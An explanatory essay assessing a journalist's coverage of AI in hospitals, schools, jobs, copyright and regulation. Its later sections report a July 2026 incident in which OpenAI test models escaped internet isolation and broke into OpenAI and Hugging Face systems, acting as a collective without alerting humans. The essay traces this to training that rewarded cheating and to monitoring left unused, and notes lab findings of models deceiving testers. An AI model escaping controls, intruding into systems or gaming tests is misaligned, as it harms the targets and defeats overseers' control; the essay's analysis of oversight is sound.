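The teacher who impressed Tyrangiel taught chemistry in Indiana to students who had been tuning out of lectures since Covid. She gave Khanmigo her lesson plan and a list of the materials in her classroom, and went back and forth with it until the lecture became a practical lab. During the class, the AI answered basic questions and told students when they were ready for her to check their work. Tyrangiel found the classroom "joyful", which he said was not common among 10th and 11th graders. One visit to an enthusiastic teacher can't show whether her students learned more chemistry, but the story suggests why teachers got more from the tool, since she knew what she wanted and could tell a good suggestion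 from a bad one.

Tyrangiel was less careful in *Everything You've Heard About AI Is Missing the Point*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. He wrote that Khanmigo could be "genuinely transformative" for children who have never had a private tutor. His own reporting from Newark gives little reason to expect that. Barrett wondered whether the keen students would have done just as well without AI, and thought smaller classes and better-paid teachers were a more promising, though more expensive, remedy.

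### Children who don't speak

The last case in the book is the furthest from a finished product. Kristy Johnson is a scientist whose son, Felix, doesn't speak. He has a genetic disorder that had only seven known cases worldwide when he was diagnosed. Parents of children who don't speak can often tell what a particular sound means, and Johnson wants AI to interpret those sounds for strangers. Roughly, researchers record a child in everyday life, a parent labels the sounds with meanings such as frustration or a request, and the researchers train a model on the labelled recordings.

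Chatbot developers can train their models on a vast amount of existing text, but Johnson has no such supply because each child's sounds are largely unique to that child and only a few people can label them. Ethics Unwrapped quotes Tyrangiel's admission that a translation device is "a ways off" and that an outsider would find it hard to see much progress. Barrett thought this was the most moving part of the book.

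### Are the gains too small?

Isaacson told Tyrangiel on PBS that he found all this somewhat disappointing, and that the bed-tracking system was something "my Hilton hotel could put in". Melissa Kearney, the economist who directs the Aspen group, suggested that most of the book's examples were evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Tyrangiel accepted that description, but told Isaacson that the evolutionary steps would lead to revolutionary ones. He told Kearney that the demand for revolution comes from AI labs with products to sell.

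His answer to Kearney is the better one, because a patient who waits 90 minutes less in an emergency room is better off whether or not the software is exciting. But Tyrangiel himself set a higher standard in 2024, when he wanted to remake the whole government and halve veteran suicides in a year. Small gains also add up only if they spread, and success at one famous hospital doesn't show that an ordinary county hospital could do the same.

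Ethics Unwrapped reviewed the book's case studies and found little evidence of impact. It acknowledged one minor success in government. In East Lansing, Michigan, cameras on recycling trucks spot items that don't belong, and the system sends the household a postcard. This verdict is a bit harsh on the sepsis alarm, since a modest contribution to a 40% fall in deaths would be a good result for most medical devices.

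Other reviewers were kinder, partly because they judged the book as reporting. Kirkus Reviews called it a "sharply observed critique of AI hype". Barrett thought it a useful reminder that AI helps only with "arduous human labor". Chafkin found the prose breezy and well observed, but added that travellers don't always come home with "a nuanced understanding of what they've seen". The sepsis figure supports his point, because Tyrangiel reported it without enough of the doubt about it.

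The book is a poor measure of what AI can do now, though. The sepsis alarm is a kind of prediction software that existed before ChatGPT, and Khanmigo started out on a model from 2023. Much of what held these projects back was old data, busy staff and bored teenagers, and a better model helps with only some of these problems.

### From calm to alarm about jobs

Tyrangiel's views on work changed more than his views on medicine or schools. On PBS in March 2024, he said most of the economists he talked to expected no dramatic change for three to five years. He said jobs such as translation and transcription would erode "tremendously" in five to ten years. He seemed to attribute this forecast to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although the bureau was then projecting modest growth for interpreters and translators. His best guess was that new kinds of jobs would replace the old ones, as they had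 after the tractor. But he pointed out that eliminating drudgery sounds great "unless you put food on your table through the act of drudgery".

Two years later he was far more worried. His Atlantic cover story of February 2026, which Kritik Bakis' *America Isn't Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs* (2026) reprints, is mostly about the speed of job losses. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, told him that job losses become a problem when they happen fast. If a profession loses 3% of its workers each year, hardly anyone notices, even though more than a quarter of the jobs are gone after a decade. (Tyrangiel wrote "a third", which is a little high.) By contrast, the United States lost 13% of its manufacturing jobs in the six years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Autor says many workers in the affected places still haven't recovered.

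Autor's colleague Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to arrive slowly because companies will have to connect it to their old computer systems. The usual comparison is electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most of the economy over time. Factories had steam engines in their basements that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so an owner had to rebuild the factory to switch. Most waited for the old equipment to wear out, and the large economic gains took 40 years to appear.

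Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks his colleagues have read the data correctly but misunderstood the technology. People had to install earlier machines, he argues, whereas smart machines can "roll themselves out". Competition then speeds adoption, because if one consulting firm uses AI to deliver the same report faster and cheaper, its rivals have to do the same or justify their prices. Korinek expected a very noticeable effect on jobs as soon as 2026.

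In *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*, a television interview by Bennett and Jacobson in April 2026, Tyrangiel described the disagreement over how quickly AI will affect jobs as a split between generations of economists. His cover story offers weak support for that claim, because Korinek is the only economist in it who argues that the change will be fast. Tyrangiel discloses that Korinek is also an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic.

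Tyrangiel's more original worry is that companies might replace people "even if the automation isn't perfect". Chief executives have spent billions on AI, investors want to see results, and cutting staff is the quickest way to produce some. He told Thompson that this concerned him even more than the speed of the technology. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, heard from executives who felt trapped because they expected to lose their own jobs if they didn't make cuts, and terrible consequences if everybody did.

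If he is right about this, a company's statement that AI caused its layoffs is poor evidence that AI can do the work. Brookings gives the example of Meta, which laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI. Some people call such announcements "AI washing", a cover for having hired too many people.

Responses to the story varied. Thompson took the predictions seriously but found it "hard to see any effect of AI at all" in the labour market at the time. In *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Cowen rejected the idea of mass unemployment altogether and expected a difficult adjustment instead. A blog post with nearly the same title as Tyrangiel's story, *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026), supported his view and identified the danger as the speed of change and the lack of public planning.

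Responding to Outside the Beltway's *AI and Jobs, Redux*, a reader who builds mainframes corrected Tyrangiel's portrayal of these large computers as relics that nobody understands. The reader said the hardware is cutting-edge and the real shortage is of people who know the old software, because companies stopped hiring enough of them. This supports Acemoglu's view that connecting AI to such systems will be slow. But Tyrangiel's reporting from the IRS suggests that AI is good at reading old code, which could speed up the work.

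### What happened to employment in 2026

On PBS in May 2026, Isaacson objected that he had been hearing such warnings for years and that the jobs numbers didn't reflect them. Tyrangiel replied that even the sceptics thought significant change by the end of the year was "inevitable". This doesn't match his cover story. In it, Acemoglu said change would be much slower than technology executives claimed, and Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, said it would take "years" to know whether AI would bring lasting gains in productivity. Korinek, who isn't a sceptic, was the economist who expected a large effect in 2026. Tyrangiel also headed a section of his Next Big Idea summary "Your job isn't going away, but it's likely to change", which is hard to reconcile with his warning on PBS that unemployment might reach 10% or 15%.

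With the year almost over, nothing like that has happened to the workforce as a whole. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but the job market was already weak before 2026. The country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, according to *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, an opinion piece by a California state senator (McNerney, 2026). McNerney fears that AI is starting to do harm, but concedes that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and interest rates.

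Layoff data support the same conclusion. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers normally lay off more people than that in a week.

The evidence of harm is stronger for young workers. The cover story discusses a 2025 Stanford paper, which found that employment had fallen by about 13% since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Other economists objected that youth employment rises and falls with the economy and that interest rates had jumped in the same period. An August 2026 follow-up by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A growing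 gap is harder to explain by a single jump in interest rates. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

Tyrangiel's calm forecast of March 2024 has held up better so far than his alarmed one of May 2026. Korinek's side can reply that a fast-moving technology could cause damage with little warning, and that by the time the damage appeared in the data, it would be too late to plan. This is a fair argument for preparing, but data that show little disruption aren't evidence for it.

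Some of the preparation would be cheap. From 1974, a federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance used retraining, wage insurance and relocation grants to help more than 5 million people hurt by foreign trade. In recent years it cost roughly half a billion dollars annually. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan co-sponsored a bill in 2018 to extend the programme to workers displaced by automation, but the bill died, and the programme's authorisation lapsed in 2022.

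Tyrangiel's most practical suggestion was to improve the government survey that most research on AI and jobs relies on. It samples 60,000 households, a number that hasn't grown in 20 years, and its response rates have fallen. Only a small fraction of those households include a 23-year-old in a job exposed to AI. He proposed a larger sample and questions about the use of AI at work, which he thought would take some extra economists and a few million dollars.

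## How dangerous does he think AI is, and how would he regulate it?

For most of the time he has covered AI, Tyrangiel thought the main danger was that the public would leave it to the companies selling it. He wanted regulation from the start, but in 2024 he mostly had privacy and fake videos in mind. By September 2026, in PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic full episode, 9/4/26* (2026), he was telling viewers they "should be very worried" about AI going rogue and calling for international control.

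### Between hype and doom

In a May 2026 PBS interview about his book, Tyrangiel complained that the people running AI labs say their technology will either cure cancer or end human existence, which "gets people to tune out right away". He didn't argue that the doomers were wrong, although PBS titled the segment "The Case Against AI Doomerism". He preferred to separate the technology from the companies and look at what it does in a hospital or a classroom. If people became defensive and let the companies decide how to use AI, he expected a lot of automation, with the profits going to those companies. He thought the public had made this mistake with social media.

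This is good advice for a sepsis alarm, which a hospital's own doctors can test and adjust. It is less helpful for the most powerful models, because the company that trains a model largely determines how it behaves. A warning can also be true even if it bores people. Lab executives have an obvious interest in making their products sound powerful, but academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who wasn't selling a chatbot, gave some of the best-known warnings.

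### What he wanted in 2024

Tyrangiel told Isaacson on PBS in March 2024 that the United States had "literally no regulation" of AI. He wanted the government to begin with privacy and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and thought it could manage "something basic" by the end of the year. Isaacson suggested the lack of rules might be why America was ahead. Tyrangiel wasn't sure it was ahead of everyone, and said he didn't want to hold back development anyway.

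He also passed on two ideas he had heard from others. One was to regulate training data so that it isn't discriminatory or "stolen from creators". The other, which he called "super ambitious", was to track advanced chips as governments track nuclear material. Building a very powerful model takes a huge number of expensive chips. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects, so a regulator that knew who held them would know who could build such a model.

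A few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register of chips is more practical than it sounds. But chips have many harmless uses, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. If somebody steals or publishes the model, the register won't do much to get it back.

President Biden had already ordered a small version of this. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Tyrangiel was therefore wrong to say there was no regulation at all, which he did in the same interview in which he praised the order as smart and comprehensive. He also called it "multi-hundred-page", but it fills 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He particularly liked that Biden had given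 much of the important work to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who understood the issues and had the industry's trust.

He complained that neither Biden nor anyone else in politics had sketched a big vision of what AI would mean for society and government. The order's more serious weakness was that the next president could cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

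Congress did act on deepfakes, a few months after Tyrangiel's deadline. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law doesn't cover faked speeches by candidates or scams that use cloned voices to get money from grandparents. The leading privacy bill of 2024 stalled that June, when a House committee cancelled its vote on it.

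### The New York Times against OpenAI

The argument about training data went to court instead, when The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Tyrangiel's column a few weeks later gave the AI side the edge, according to Best of AI. Expecting the AI companies to win is consistent with wanting a law that protects creators.

The case depends on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, and the two central to this case are whether the copier has made something new out of the work and whether the copying damages the market for the original. OpenAI says its models analyse articles to learn patterns. The Times says OpenAI used its journalism to build a substitute for it.

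His forecast looks reasonable so far, though no one has won. A judge narrowed the case in spring 2025 but let it proceed, according to NPR's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). That June, two judges in other cases ruled that training on books was fair use. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* cites both rulings in the company's defense. It leaves out that one judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and that the other said companies would often lose if authors brought better evidence of harm to the market for their work.

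In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case, telling the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The Times replied that the administration was siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work the companies had stolen. In November the judge had still not ruled on fair use, and publishers were claiming rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

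The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, may have the most sensible position in the case. It backed neither party, arguing that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably wasn't. A newspaper loses readers when a chatbot reproduces its current articles, whatever older articles the model was trained on.

Tyrangiel's current employer, The Atlantic, is one of more than 20 publications that OpenAI lists as partners.

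### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Tyrangiel called this the first time we had seen AI "commit a felony". Legally, only a person can commit a felony, but his point was that nobody had told the models to do it, and OpenAI agrees. He said America tends to regulate after a catastrophe, and that this was the best warning anyone could hope for because it did so little damage. The next target might be a power grid or a hospital.

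The models in July were dangerous because they were so capable. At the Post, he had written about a different kind of failure, hallucination, in which a model gets its job wrong. The title "Someday Soon, We'll Miss AI's Hallucinations" treats that flaw as temporary.

He was right that the incident was serious, but he made its ending more mysterious than it was. "Nobody caught the agents," he said, claiming that they suddenly stopped in a sort of mass death that nobody could explain, perhaps because someone at OpenAI had accidentally unplugged them. In fact, Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had detected the intruder, removed it and gone to law enforcement. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. OpenAI had published its account nine days before Tyrangiel went on television.

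He also said the agents were at large for weeks before anyone noticed, though Hugging Face found the intrusion within days. His criticism of the supervision is still fair, because an OpenAI team had seen early signs of trouble in late May, and the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't understand what those signs meant.

Tyrangiel described the agents as a "hive mind", with some sacrificing themselves for the rest. In OpenAI's account, agents did cooperate and call themselves a collective, but they also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they judged it unethical. Tyrangiel also said none of them thought to alert a human, which OpenAI's account doesn't contradict.

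He blamed the models' behaviour on one mistake, a task that asked them to find a file that didn't exist. OpenAI gives broader causes. Its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, 198 of the test's 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the company hadn't monitored the test as it did much of its other work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That suggests the tools work, but it is rather worrying that the company already had monitors of this kind and wasn't using them on its riskiest tests.

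Tyrangiel joked that there was no American outcry because the victim, Hugging Face, was a "ridiculously named French company", but NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes the company as based in New York.

### Was there really no federal response?

Tyrangiel said there was "really no federal response" to the break-in, and that no national regime was forcing the companies to negotiate. The second claim seems to conflict with what the government had done in June.

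On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says near the start that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". However, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes its structure as closely mirroring the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked.

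Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July. OpenAI then came under government pressure and at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

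So the government could force companies to negotiate, and had done so, but it had no published set of rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration still hadn't released the framework, which left it unclear which models were covered. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the order to Anthropic as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided that outsiders assessed it and the law guarded against political favouritism. Tyrangiel's complaint would have been stronger if he had said that the United States had a regulatory regime, but an arbitrary one. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, comes closer to his view.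 She thought the June order laid the basis for proper oversight but failed to make it mandatory.

His first claim is better supported, because the June measures came before the break-in and so can't have been a response to it. They also weren't designed for anything like it. The framework covers models that a company is about to release, but the model mainly responsible in July was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Export controls restrict who may use a model, and no outside user was involved. The order also told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*), but no person had set out to break into Hugging Face. The measures leave an obvious gap in how companies use powerful models internally.

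Tyrangiel's precedent for a quick response doesn't fill that gap. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, disabled about a tenth of the internet, and within weeks the government had backed a new emergency team called CERT. CERT mostly shared warnings and coordinated repairs. It couldn't order companies to act, though Tyrangiel said it "oversaw cybersecurity" for years. The June order had already called for something similar, a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

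### Atoms for Peace

His larger proposal was to treat AI as the world had treated nuclear energy. AI executives often make this comparison, and Tyrangiel acknowledged that people mock it, but he said "I think it's real". He cited Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech as a president's proposal that rival countries work together to control a dangerous technology that few people understood. He wanted China included in the discussions. He expected more incidents unless some force brought everyone in, because voluntary efforts leave companies out. For example, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security partnership with companies such as Amazon and Apple, didn't include OpenAI or Meta.

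The comparison suits Tyrangiel's position better than he explained. Eisenhower offered other countries help with nuclear power, and his speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Countries get the useful technology and accept inspectors in return, which is roughly what someone who wants both adoption and rules should ask for. But the arrangement also spread nuclear know-how. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

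AI would be harder to inspect than enrichment plants because a country can copy a model and send it elsewhere electronically. Inspectors would also have to understand the models, and Tyrangiel claimed that only a few hundred people do, all of them at the leading labs. That would leave nobody to carry out his plan, but it's an exaggeration. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report.

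### Data centres

He was more sympathetic to public anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. He said that because AI is software, people who fear for their jobs have had nothing physical to be angry at, but now billionaires are putting data centres next to their towns without much discussion. Trump had said a community with a data centre gets jobs, income and lower taxes. Tyrangiel agreed there would be some jobs, but thought most people didn't expect to share in the wealth, and that some cared more about noise and blight. He had interviewed Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and found that Bannon agreed with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders on the issue.

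But when the host, Jeffrey Goldberg, asked whether AI companies could do what they wanted without data centres, Tyrangiel said no. He said the country needed more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, if it wanted to compete. He added that nobody had worked out where the extra electricity would come from or who would pay for it.

Tyrangiel was too relaxed about data centres' use of water. He said most of them recycle it, but many cool their machines by evaporation, and recycling doesn't recover the water that evaporates. On electricity, he thought people needed to see how they would benefit. They probably also need a guarantee that the companies will pay for the new power lines. A state utility regulator could give them that even if they still disliked AI.

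### Did he change his mind?

Tyrangiel arguably changed his mind about how dangerous AI is. In May 2026 he complained that talk of doom put people off. Less than four months later he defended the comparison between AI and nuclear energy and asked what would happen when AI agents reached the banking system.

On the other hand, he had always wanted rules. He asked "What are we waiting for?" about regulation in March 2024 and again in September 2026. The idea of tracking chips already involved the nuclear comparison. After the break-in, he still thought AI could be useful. In the September interview he praised software that can find signs of heart disease in a cheap, routine heart test, and said AI could make almost every system that runs on data 25% to 50% better, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

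His policy stayed much the same while his estimate of the danger rose. In 2024 he worried about what people would do with AI, and by late 2026 he also worried about what AI systems would do without being asked. That was a reasonable response to evidence that was only partly new. Researchers had been publishing laboratory examples of models cheating and deceiving their testers since 2024, well before his book came out.

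That bears on the main objection to his approach, which is that a writer who concentrates on useful applications will make severe risks look smaller than they are. Nearly all the systems he admires leave the decision to a person, as when software alerts a doctor, who decides what to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, worked unsupervised for days, and companies are selling more and more systems that act on their own. Readers could finish a book about supervised systems with little idea why anyone was frightened of AI.

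Tyrangiel argues that warnings alone don't help people understand AI. He thinks people who hear that it will save or destroy the world stop listening and leave the decisions to the companies. He is probably right that fear teaches people very little, but his own account of the data centre protests suggests that frightened people don't always stop listening, since many of them are protesting. People also can't judge whether a lab has its research models under control by learning how a sepsis alarm works.
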